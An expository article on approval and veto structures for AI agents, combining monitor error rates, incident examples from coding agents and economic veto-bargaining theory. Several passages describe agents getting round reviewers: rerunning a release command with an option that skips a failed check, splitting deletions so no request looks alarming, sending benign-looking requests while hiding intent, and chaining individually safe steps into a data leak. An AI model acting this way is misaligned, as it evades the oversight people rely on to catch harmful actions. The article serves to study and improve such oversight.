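# Approval and veto structures for AI systems that propose actions or plans

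## What it means to put an AI system's proposals under review

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as run commands, edit files and send messages. Developers often require an agent to propose an action, or a plan for several actions, and wait until a person, a program or another model approves it. Legislatures and competition authorities used such arrangements long before software companies did, and much of what researchers know about them comes from those institutions.

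A user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues may still need them. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches some of them, and issues a command to delete those. The case is based on an entry in Anthropic's incident log and appears in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent.

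The agent is the proposer, and the reviewer is whoever or whatever decides if the deletion may go ahead. If the reviewer refuses, the branches stay where they are. This is the default outcome, meaning what happens when a proposal is not approved. Anthropic wants its own reviewer to refuse here, since the request was vague, nobody can reverse the deletion, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Refusing does little harm because old branches can sit there another week without causing problems. The default outcome is worse when an agent proposes a repair to a failing server, because without the repair the server keeps failing. A reviewer with doubts about the repair has to weigh them against that.

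### The design choices

Most working systems combine different kinds of reviewers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which rules that forbid certain actions come first and override everything else, rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and a person decides whatever is left. Huang and Zhou sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual for a feature of its coding agent Codex, describes a second model taking the person's place. This changes only who decides, so the agent gains no new access.

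The information a reviewer sees probably matters as much as who the reviewer is. Anthropic's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. OpenAI's reviewer doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning either, but it does see the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. When Anthropic tried including these, its reviewer got worse at catching agents that overreach. But without them, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

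Many actions never reach a reviewer. Anthropic lets its agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. OpenAI exempts routine work inside the sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network. If one of these unreviewed actions goes wrong, the reviewer has made no error, so measurements of the reviewer won't show the failure.

Review structures also differ in what the reviewer may do with a proposal. Under veto-only review, the reviewer can only accept or reject it. A reviewer with amendment power can also change it before the agent carries it out. LangChain's *Human in the loop* documents a toolkit for building agents that supports both. For each tool, the developer decides whether a person may approve a call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer in the tool's place. The reviewer of the branch deletion could use amendment power to remove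 the server from the proposal and keep the local clean-up, whereas a veto would let her choose only between the deletion as proposed and no clean-up. However, LangChain warns that a large edit to a call may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times.

Developers also have to choose the unit of approval. Action-level approval means a separate decision on each step, such as one shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Plan-level approval means one decision on a whole sequence before the agent starts. The line between the two depends on what counts as one step, which is a choice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single shell command can combine many small operations and affect much more than a mouse click, though a click that confirms a deletion is also dangerous. Anthropic treats a chain of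 linked commands as one action. In a complex plan, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so whoever approves the plan approves some steps that nobody can specify yet. People seem to treat plans and single actions differently, since users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Review can have one stage or several. In staged approval, a proposal must pass two or more steps, any of which can stop it. Anthropic's reviewing model also has two steps, but a command needs approval from only one of them. A quick first check, instructed to err on the side of blocking, approves most commands outright. It sends the rest to a slower check, which reasons about the case and makes the final decision. With the same checks, requiring both to approve would let fewer bad commands through but block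 more good ones.

A refusal may come with denial feedback, the reason for the refusal, which the proposer can use to revise. This helps an agent find an acceptable version of its proposal, but would also help it reword an unacceptable one. OpenAI's system returns the reviewer's rationale and instructs the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround, but to propose a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the number of tries. Anthropic's system calls in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, while OpenAI's ends the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews.

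Sometimes no reviewer answers a request. Under LangChain's newer per-call setting, the request then stays pending. OpenAI's system reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. *Exec approvals*, part of the documentation for the openly available agent OpenClaw, describes three options for when a command needs approval and no one can be reached: block it, allow it only if it is on a list, or allow it. The developer chooses among them, and the default is to block the command. Under the most permissive option, a lack of response counts as approval, so a proposal can go ahead without persuading a reviewer if none is available.

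### How a harmful sequence passes one step at a time

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, summarizes it, and emails the summary to someone outside the company. These are all routine kinds of action for an agent, so a reviewer who judges each step separately has little reason to stop any of them, even though together they leak confidential data.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines safety drift as a sequence of actions that breaks a safety rule even though each action counts as safe when judged in its immediate context. To test how well reviewers catch it, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent through 40 simulated office and technical tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of the runs, 38 of which contained a violation. A language model that judged each step with no memory of the earlier ones caught 20 of the 38 and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 harmless runs. When it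 could see the three most recent actions, it caught 22 but flagged 16 harmless runs, so it may just have become more likely to flag any run.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. It uses earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. It caught 36 of the 38 violations, with 4 false alarms. The comparison favours the monitor, because Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled the runs with much the same rules that it applies, and those rules cannot distinguish an email with the personal details removed from one that leaks them. The measurement is weak, but as a matter of logic, a reviewer who sees only the separate actions still cannot find a harm that lies in their combination.

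One remedy is to approve whole plans, provided they are specific enough. Another is to keep approving single actions but give the reviewer the history, as Anthropic does when it shows its reviewing model the earlier commands of the session. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) identifies the same problem but seeks to address it outside review, with an agent that considers the accumulated risk when choosing its next action. Huang and Zhou would add containment, such as network restrictions and spending caps, because approval gates can let through actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

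### Two errors, and what an approval rate leaves out

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of bad proposals it approves, and its false rejection rate is the share of good proposals it rejects. Engineers often call these the "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate", and call one minus the miss rate "recall". Whether a proposal is bad depends on more than the command. Deleting the branches on the server, for example, would be fine if the user had asked for exactly that.

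Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad. Write m for the miss rate and f for the false rejection rate. The reviewer then approves this share of all proposals:

approval rate = 0.99 × (1 − f) + 0.01 × m

A reviewer that catches no bad proposals has an approval rate only one percentage point higher than one that catches them all. The table shows some cases, and its last row applies the two error rates that Anthropic measured for its full two-step reviewer to these 10,000 invented proposals.

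| What the reviewer does | Bad proposals it rejects | Good proposals it rejects | Approval rate | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects exactly the bad ones | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects 100 good ones | 0 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Rejects 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 99% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Errs at Anthropic's measured rates | 83 | about 40 | 98.8% | 17% | 0.4% |

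Three of these reviewers approve 99% of what they see. One is perfect and one does nothing but harm.

Because bad proposals are rare, most alarms can be false. Anthropic's quick first check, used alone, misses only 6.6% of overreaching actions but flags 8.5% of ordinary ones. If about 100 of 10,000 proposals were bad, it would flag about 93 of those and some 840 good ones, so nine in ten alarms would be false. The slower check removes nearly all of those false alarms but lets more bad commands through.

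The miss rate is also hard to measure because overreaching actions are rare. Anthropic estimated false rejections from 10,000 real tool calls, but misses from only 52 real overreaching actions. A sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage at OpenAI and used partly synthetic cases to test safety in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They rightly report recall on those cases separately from the approval rate on real traffic.

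A human reviewer's miss rate may also change during the day. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. We would expect a high approval rate from a tired reviewer, but also from an attentive one whose agent seldom proposes anything bad.

### Four ways in which review changes what happens

The simplest effect of review is filtering. The agent proposes what it would have proposed anyway, and the reviewer blocks some of those proposals. At Anthropic's error rates, the reviewer approves 17 of the 100 bad proposals and blocks about 40 good ones.

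The proposer often tries again after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, in which the reviewing model rejected seven. The agent found what they call a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In the branch case, a good revision would be a list of branches with a question attached. But Anthropic's incident log also describes an agent that, after its command to release software failed an automatic check, ran the command again with an option that skips the check.

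Training can change the proposer. If developers reward a model whenever a reviewer approves its proposal, training strengthens whatever won approval, including proposals the reviewer approved by mistake. Problems can also arise when the reward doesn't depend on approval. Trębacz and colleagues observe that an agent optimised to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat the approval boundary as one more obstacle.

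Anticipated rejection is the proposer's expectation that the reviewer would turn some proposals down, and it can affect what is proposed even if the reviewer never refuses anything. An agent whose instructions say that deletions on the server need approval might propose a local clean-up instead, or ask to delete the server's branches a few at a time so that no single request looks alarming. Trębacz and colleagues concede that a model which hides its intent could send their reviewer requests that look benign, or work inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Training can instil this expectation, so the two effects may occur together, and a log with no refusals is not enough to tell them apart.

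When an AI system revises its proposals after review, is trained on reviewers' decisions, or anticipates those decisions, its proposals may improve or may only become more likely to pass. The approval rate can rise in either case. To tell which has happened, someone has to evaluate the approved actions after they are carried out, without relying on the judgment of the reviewer who approved them.

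A miss rate from a fixed set of test cases has the same limitation, since it describes how the reviewer performs on those proposals only. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewing model recognised the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's consent. For example, when a user had said "clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of changes awaiting a merge), the reviewer took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history. If an agent began to make more proposals of this kind, through training or because it expected them to pass, the miss rate would rise above 17% even though the reviewer had not changed.

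## Theory: how a veto changes what a strategic proposer offers

A strategic proposer has a fixed aim, works out what the reviewer would accept, and offers whichever acceptable proposal best serves that aim. Economists and political scientists have modelled such proposers since the 1970s. In their models, a veto affects outcomes mainly because the proposer anticipates rejection, and the reviewer can fare badly even if she never rejects a proposal.

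### One offer, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. An official proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. If they vote it down, spending reverts to a level the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount. The official wants the largest budget that a majority will approve, and knows how everyone would vote. Later economists simplified this to one proposer and one reviewer under veto-only review.

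In a simple model, the possible outcomes are points on a line, the proposer and the reviewer each prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal point, and the reviewer accepts when indifferent. If the default outcome is at 0, the reviewer's ideal at 0.3 and the proposer's ideal at 1, the reviewer accepts any proposal from 0 to 0.6, because all of these are at least as close to her ideal as the default is. The proposer therefore offers 0.6, which leaves the reviewer exactly as far from her ideal as if nobody had proposed anything.

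If the default is −0.4 instead, it is 0.7 from the reviewer's ideal, so she accepts anything up to 1.0 and the proposer gets what he wants. Her preferences and her veto are the same as before, but she ends up 0.7 from her ideal. In general, when the default d is below her ideal v, she accepts anything from d to 2v − d. The proposer offers that upper limit or his own ideal, whichever is lower.

| Default | What the reviewer accepts | Result | Distance from her ideal of 0.3 |
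|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.4 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | only 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the last row the two sides want to move in opposite directions, so the default stays in place.

A reviewer who can amend proposals at no cost, rather than only accept or veto them, will change an offer of 0.6 to 0.3, her own ideal. The proposer, whose ideal is 1, still gains because 0.3 is higher than the default of 0. If the default is 0.5, however, a proposer who expects the edit would rather propose nothing, because any proposal lets the reviewer move the outcome down to 0.3.

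Romer and Rosenthal's original model, with many voters, has the same relation between default and result. As long as the default lies below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the approved budget. In one of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

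Romer and Rosenthal used their model to criticise a reform then before Congress, under which federal programmes would have to justify their budgets from zero every few years. An agency gains from a default of zero if it controls the proposal and most legislators would hate to lose its work, even though the reform's supporters meant it to restrain agencies. Romer and Rosenthal argued that a default above zero would control such budgets better. By the same logic, most voters can be better off when an official may levy some tax without asking them, because this raises the default level of spending. They proposed to test the model on school budgets in Oregon, where an old formula gave each district a different default.

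The calculation assumes a single proposal. A setter who can make a series of proposals to a group of voters, each voted on against the outcome of the previous vote, may get her favourite outcome whatever the initial default. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) find that she does if preferences meet a condition, which holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough.

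### When the proposer doesn't know what will pass

A proposer usually has to guess what the reviewer will accept. Suppose the default is still 0 and the proposer's ideal is still 1, but the reviewer's ideal v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the reviewer knows v. The proposer's payoff from an outcome x is 2x − x², which rises more and more slowly from 0 at the default to 1 at his ideal. This makes him risk-averse, meaning he prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average.

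If he makes a single offer p, the reviewer accepts when p is at least as close to her ideal as 0 is, that is, when v is at least p/2. The probability of this is 1 − p/2, so his expected payoff is

(1 − p/2) × (2p − p²)

The proposer's expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where the reviewer accepts two times in three and the payoff is 16/27, or about 0.59. Asking for 1 would win approval only half the time and give the proposer an expected payoff of 0.50.

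If he instead offers every outcome from 0 to 1 and lets the reviewer choose, she picks her ideal and never rejects. His expected payoff is the average of 2v − v² over all values of v, which is 2/3, or about 0.67. So he does better by giving her the choice than by making his best single offer. He no longer gets more than she wants, but he also never ends up with the default because he misjudged what she would accept.

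If the reviewer's loss grows with the square of the distance from her ideal, 2/3 is also the single offer that serves her best on average. A proposer who cared only about her welfare, but had only one guess at her ideal, would make the same offer and be rejected just as often. A rejection rate of one in three therefore does not prove that the two sides want different things.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, worked out when the proposer does best by offering the full range. In their model, the proposer knows only how likely each possible ideal of the reviewer's is, no money changes hands, and he can commit to a menu from which the reviewer picks one item or none. They compared all procedures of this kind, including those with rounds of messages or lotteries over outcomes. They found that the full range is best if, between the default and the proposer's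 ideal, higher reviewer ideals are no more likely than lower ones, or if the proposer is risk-averse enough. In either case, the danger of a veto outweighs the chance of getting the reviewer to accept more than she wants.

The proposer's best offer depends on his attitude to risk and on where the reviewer's ideal is likely to lie. If his payoff is x, he is indifferent to risk, and in the uniform example he gets 0.50 on average whether he offers only 1 or the full range. If the reviewer's ideal is also more likely to be high (say, with a probability density of 2v), offering only 1 wins approval three times in four and gives him 0.75 on average, compared with 0.67 for the full range, so he has no reason to compromise.

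For many common distributions, the best menu lies between these extremes and runs from some minimum up to the proposer's ideal. Kartik and colleagues show that the minimum falls as the proposer becomes more risk-averse and rises as the reviewer becomes more likely to share the proposer's aims, so an ally gets fewer options. In most of the economic theory of delegation, an ally gets more discretion, because the principal gives discretion in order to use the agent's knowledge. The proposer in this model gives discretion only to avoid a veto, which an ally is less likely to use.

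Offering the full range is also not best if the proposer is certain that the reviewer wants some change. For example, if the reviewer's ideal is at least 0.3, even the most reluctant reviewer would accept 0.6, so the proposer should leave everything below 0.6 off the menu.

Letting the reviewer speak first helps a little. In a 1989 model by Matthews, which Kartik and colleagues use as a comparison, she can send a message that doesn't bind her and doesn't itself change her payoff. In one equilibrium of the uniform example (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), she threatens a veto if her ideal is below about 0.79, and the proposer then offers about 0.59. If she makes no threat, he offers 1.

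| What the proposer does | How often she rejects | His expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Offers only his ideal, 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Makes the best single offer, 2/3 | 33% | 0.59 |
| Hears from her, then makes one offer | 29% | 0.62 |
| Offers the whole range | 0% | 0.67 |
| Knows her ideal, then makes one offer | 0% | 0.83 |

The reviewer rejects nothing in either of the last two rows, but her outcomes are very different. When she can choose from the whole range, she always gets her ideal. When the proposer knows her ideal and it is below one half, he offers exactly twice that amount, which leaves her no better off than the default.

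The reviewer may still depend on the proposer for the menu. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a manager who knows what sort of person she wants to hire but has no time to find candidates, so she relies on a search committee, which can keep some candidates off the list. Similarly, a reviewer choosing among three plans from an agent cannot pick a plan that the agent left out. If all three go further than she wants, they are little better than a single plan.

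### Choosing what the reviewer learns

The reviewer often doesn't know her own ideal, as we have assumed she does so far, because it depends on facts she hasn't checked. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) study this case in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*. At the start neither side knows the reviewer's ideal, but the proposer can design any test that bears on it and must disclose the result truthfully. The reviewer's loss again grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and her ideal, so she accepts a proposal p above the default of 0 exactly when p is no more than twice her average estimate of her ideal.

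Suppose that ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. With no information, her average estimate is 0, so she rejects every proposal above the default. If she learned her exact ideal from a test, the best single offer would again be 2/3, and she would accept it only when her ideal was at least 1/3, which happens one time in three. The proposer's expected payoff, using 2x − x², would be about 0.30.

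The proposer does best with a much coarser test, one that shows only whether the vetoer's ideal is above −1/3. Two times in three it is, and her average estimate of her ideal then becomes 1/3, so she accepts a proposal of 2/3. This doubles the proposer's expected payoff to about 0.59. But in half of the cases she approves, her ideal is below 1/3 and the default would have suited her better, even though she reasoned correctly and was told nothing false. Her losses in those cases cancel her gains in the others, so on average she is exactly as well off as she would have been under the default.

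The effect is even stronger if she already knows that her ideal is between 0 and 1. Her average estimate is then 0.5, so she accepts the proposer's ideal of 1 without any test. A reviewer who knew her exact ideal would have limited him to 2/3.

These results require the proposer to commit to the test. If he privately knew her ideal and could only tell her about it, he would gain nothing, because he wants her approval whatever the truth is and she would discount what he said. Kim and colleagues' simple rule also depends on squared loss. If her loss instead grows in proportion to distance, her decision depends on more than the average, and the proposer may benefit from a test even when her ideal is certain to be above the default.

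### Rejecting good proposals to get better ones

A reviewer can also use her veto to influence which of several possible proposals she receives. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, start from merger control. A firm may have several possible mergers in mind, but it proposes only one to the competition authority, which can assess that merger but cannot see the others.

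Suppose one merger would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, while another would raise profits by 7 and benefit consumers by 3. An authority that wants the largest total gain prefers the second, which is worth 10 overall, compared with 6 for the first. The firm proposes the first if the authority approves every merger with a positive total, but the second if the authority blocks any merger that harms consumers. Sometimes only the first merger is possible, and the stricter rule then forgoes a gain of 6. With these numbers, the stricter rule is better on average if the firm has both options more than 60% of the time.

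In the general model, a proposer has an uncertain number of projects, each with a value u to the proposer and v to the reviewer. The reviewer announces which combinations of u and v she will permit, and the proposer then submits the permitted project it values most. She can verify both values of the submitted project but cannot pay the proposer to choose well. Armstrong and Vickers show that if the proposer sometimes has a choice of projects, the reviewer's best rule forbids some that would benefit her. The higher a project's u, the further above break-even the minimum v she should require.

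If she permits every project that benefits her at all, she can do better by raising the bar slightly. She loses only projects worth almost nothing to her, and the proposer may move to its next choice, which is probably worth considerably more to her. She should keep raising the bar until a project that just clears it is worth exactly what she would expect from that next choice.

The rule can be calculated for simple cases. Suppose that the proposer has four projects on average (with the number following a Poisson distribution), that u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and v anywhere from −1 to 1, and that the two are independent. The reviewer cares only about v. Write r(u) for the lowest v that she should accept from a project worth u to the proposer. Armstrong and Vickers's condition becomes

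r′(u) = (1 − r(u))², with r(0) = 0

and its solution is r(u) = u / (1 + u). So she should accept anything beneficial if the proposer barely cares about it, but demand at least 0.5 from a project that the proposer likes as much as possible. This raises her expected payoff from 0.43 to 0.50. It also raises the share of cases in which no project goes ahead from 14% to 25%. Anyone who judged this reviewer by her false rejection rate would conclude that she had got worse.

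Under some regularity conditions, the reviewer should permit a smaller share of projects when the proposer has more to choose from. But if finding projects takes effort, a proposer who expects refusal may not look for them, which is a reason to permit more. Armstrong and Vickers find that the reviewer may then do best to permit some projects that harm her, to keep the proposer searching.

She also has to keep to her rule when breaking it would benefit her. If the proposer submits a project that it strongly prefers and that is worth 0.4 to her, she would do better to approve it than to follow the rule. But if the proposer expects her to approve it, it will not submit anything else. Keeping to the rule is hard for a human reviewer who judges each proposal on its merits, while a program applies the rule every time.

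### Favouring what looks acceptable

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models a reviewer who cannot check what a project is worth. The proposer and the reviewer get the same value from each project, so both want the best one. They disagree only about the default, which is worth something to the reviewer and nothing to the proposer.

In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7, and project two either 4 or 6. Each value is equally likely, and the two projects' values are independent. Only the proposer knows the actual values. He recommends one project, and the reviewer accepts it or takes the default. Project two is worth more on average (5 against 4), but if he always recommends the better project, a recommendation of project one is better news. Project one is better only when it is worth 7, so the reviewer learns its exact value. Project two is better whenever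 project one is worth 1, so when he recommends project two, she learns only that it is worth 4 or 6, which is still 5 on average.

If the default is worth 5.2, a reviewer who trusted such honest advice would accept project one and refuse project two. The proposer would then recommend project one even when it was worth 1, because he gets nothing from a refusal. In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, he does this only some of the time. When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, he recommends project one with probability 1/3. His recommendations of project two become more credible because he makes fewer of them when it is worth only 4. The reviewer accepts every recommendation of project one and a quarter of those for project two.

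Che and colleagues call this pandering. It harms both sides, although they agree about which project is better. The reviewer's expected payoff is 5.75, but if the default were worth 5, the proposer would be honest and she would get 6. A better default makes her worse off here because a reviewer who is harder to satisfy receives more distorted advice. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a better default makes the reviewer better off. Once the default is worth more than 5.5, no recommendation persuades her and she always takes the default.

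She would do better to give up her veto and let the proposer decide, which is worth 6. Promising in advance to accept project two a quarter of the time is slightly better, at about 6.08. The acceptance rates are the same as before, but because she has committed to them, the proposer no longer needs to distort his advice to keep her willing to follow it.

Che and colleagues extend the result to values drawn from continuous distributions, under an assumption about how the projects rank. The proposer is honest when the default is poor, panders more as the default improves, and loses all influence once it is good enough. He panders towards the project that looks best *given that he recommends it*, which may not be the one with the higher average value. They note that the problem would disappear if the reviewer could observe a project's value after the recommendation, as she can in Armstrong and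 Vickers's model.

### What carries over to AI systems

Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that his and Romer's model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". To get a prediction, an analyst has to specify what everyone wants and knows, what the rules are, and how far ahead the voters look. A language model fits some of these requirements worse than a school superintendent does. It may have no stable preference over outcomes, and rewording a request could change which plan it favours. Its designers can also change its objective, while economists take the proposer's aims as given. If designers could give an agent exactly the reviewer's aims, it would offer 0.3 in the first example, and the reviewer would lose nothing by having only a veto.

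Training can still produce the strategic offer in a model that has no intentions and no idea of what a reviewer is. Suppose developers train a proposer by trial and error, with a reward equal to the outcome's value on the proposer's scale if the reviewer approves and zero if she doesn't. In the first example, the reward rises with the offer up to 0.6 and then drops to zero, so training pushes offers up towards 0.6. In the uncertain case, the average reward for an offer p is (1 − p/2) × (2p − p²). A strategic proposer would maximise the same expression, which peaks at p = 2/3.

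Rewarding approval alone has a different effect. If the reviewer accepts everything from 0 to 0.6, all of those offers receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. If her ideal is uncertain, smaller offers pass more often, so training pushes proposals towards the default, where they are safe but achieve almost nothing. To predict how a veto will affect an agent's proposals, a developer therefore needs to know what else the reward depends on.

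Pandering should survive too, and could get worse. In Che and colleagues' example, the reviewer always accepts project one and accepts project two a quarter of the time. With those acceptance rates, a model rewarded only for approval would learn to recommend project one every time, regardless of its value. Project one is worth 4 on average, less than the default of 5.2, so the reviewer in the economic model would stop accepting it, but a software reviewer that never learns how approved proposals turned out would have no basis for changing its acceptance rates.

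Armstrong and Vickers's result can apply to a program that doesn't want anything, as long as it selects among plans as the firm selects among possible mergers. For example, a program might generate twenty plans, discard those that break a known rule, and submit the one that scores highest for finishing the task. A stricter rule would then lead the program to submit better plans, provided that the score and the reviewer's interests differ and that the program moves to its next plan when one is forbidden. If the program instead picks its plan without regard to the rule and stops when the reviewer refuses, good plans that are rejected are lost. Coding agents do sometimes move to another option, as in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot from OpenAI, but its seven refusals are too few to estimate how often.

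It is less clear how much of the theory of persuasion applies. Kim and colleagues assume that the reviewer draws exactly the right inference from each test, which a software reviewer may not do. But an agent often decides which checks to run before it asks for approval. If vague but reassuring checks win approval more often than precise ones, training on approval would favour them, even if the agent reports every result accurately. Such checks could sway a reviewer that sees the output of the agent's tools, as OpenAI's does and Anthropic's doesn't.

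The argument for menus transfers least well to AI systems, because it explains why a self-interested proposer would choose to offer a menu. Nothing suggests that a language model would start doing so by itself, but developers can instruct an agent to submit several plans.

The default affects what gets approved even when the proposer isn't strategic. If the proposer picks its offers at random between 0 and 1, the reviewer whose ideal is 0.3 accepts 60% of them when the default is 0 and all of them when it is −0.4. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law sets the default and the official cannot change it. An agent can sometimes change it, because many of its actions need no approval. If it takes a service apart before asking to install the replacement, a refusal leaves the user with a broken service. This could happen through careless ordering of the steps as easily as through strategy, and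 the reviewer would be under the same pressure to approve. Developers can reduce that pressure by improving the default, for instance by automatically restoring the last working version whenever the reviewer refuses.

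## Theory: several reviewers, several stages and repeated attempts

The reviewer in these models decides alone and only once. Many real systems have two or more reviewers, or let an agent try again after a refusal. The error rates of such systems depend on how they combine the separate decisions and on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

### All must approve, or any may approve

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones: a hierarchy, where a project needs everyone's approval, and a polyarchy, where one person's approval is enough.

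Suppose that two reviewers each have a miss rate of 0.2 and a false rejection rate of 0.1, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If both must approve, a bad proposal has to get past both, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A good proposal passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the false rejection rate is 0.19. If one approval is enough, a bad proposal fails only when both reviewers reject it, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The miss rate is then 0.36, and the false rejection rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

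For n reviewers with miss rate m and false rejection rate f, the same reasoning gives:

all must approve: miss rate = mⁿ, false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

any may approve: miss rate = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, false rejection rate = fⁿ

Each structure reduces one type of error but increases the other. A majority vote among three such reviewers reduces both, giving a miss rate of about 0.10 and a false rejection rate of about 0.03, but every proposal may need three reviews.

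The better structure depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, requiring a second approval stops 16 more bad proposals than a single reviewer would, but also blocks 891 more good ones. Accepting either reviewer's approval lets through 16 more bad proposals and 891 more good ones than a single reviewer would. So if one bad proposal does more harm than blocking 56 good ones, both reviewers should have to approve, and if it does less, either should be enough. Ignoring the time and money spent on reviews, at least one of these two rules always does at least as well as a single reviewer. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to any number of reviewers and shows that letting any one of them approve becomes a relatively better rule as the mix of proposals improves.

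Reviews take effort, and the two structures need different numbers of them. When both reviewers must approve, the second can skip proposals the first rejected, so the example needs an average of 1.89 reviews per proposal. When either reviewer can approve, the second can skip proposals the first accepted, which lowers the average to 1.11 because nearly all the proposals in the example are good. Both reviewers could also work at the same time, which always takes two reviews per proposal but reduces waiting.

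### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Two reviewers who make identical mistakes are no better than one. Between independence and this extreme, if ρ is the correlation between their errors on bad proposals, the probability that both miss one is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The table applies this to the two reviewers above, with the same correlation for false rejections.

| Correlation of errors | Both must approve: miss rate, false rejection rate | Either may approve: miss rate, false rejection rate |
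|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4%, 19% | 36%, 1% |
| 0.5 | 12%, 14.5% | 28%, 5.5% |
| 1 | 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% |

Researchers have measured such correlations mostly for language models that judge text, which is a different task from approving an agent's actions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on nearly 5% with this correlation. The estimate is rough (0.42 to 0.68) because the models made few errors. The correlation was similar, at 0.60, on a second dataset where the same models were right only 71% of the time.

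A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, according to a standard formula:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of judges, n, grows, this approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty, measured by how much those people disagreed, explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

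The evidence is mixed on whether developers can avoid shared errors by choosing reviewers from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same provider (0.40) and from different ones (0.42). Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, whichever company made them. We can't use the 60% in the formula above because it doesn't measure how often two models are both wrong.

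*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the review of an agent's work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also has no raw output for the same-model reviews.

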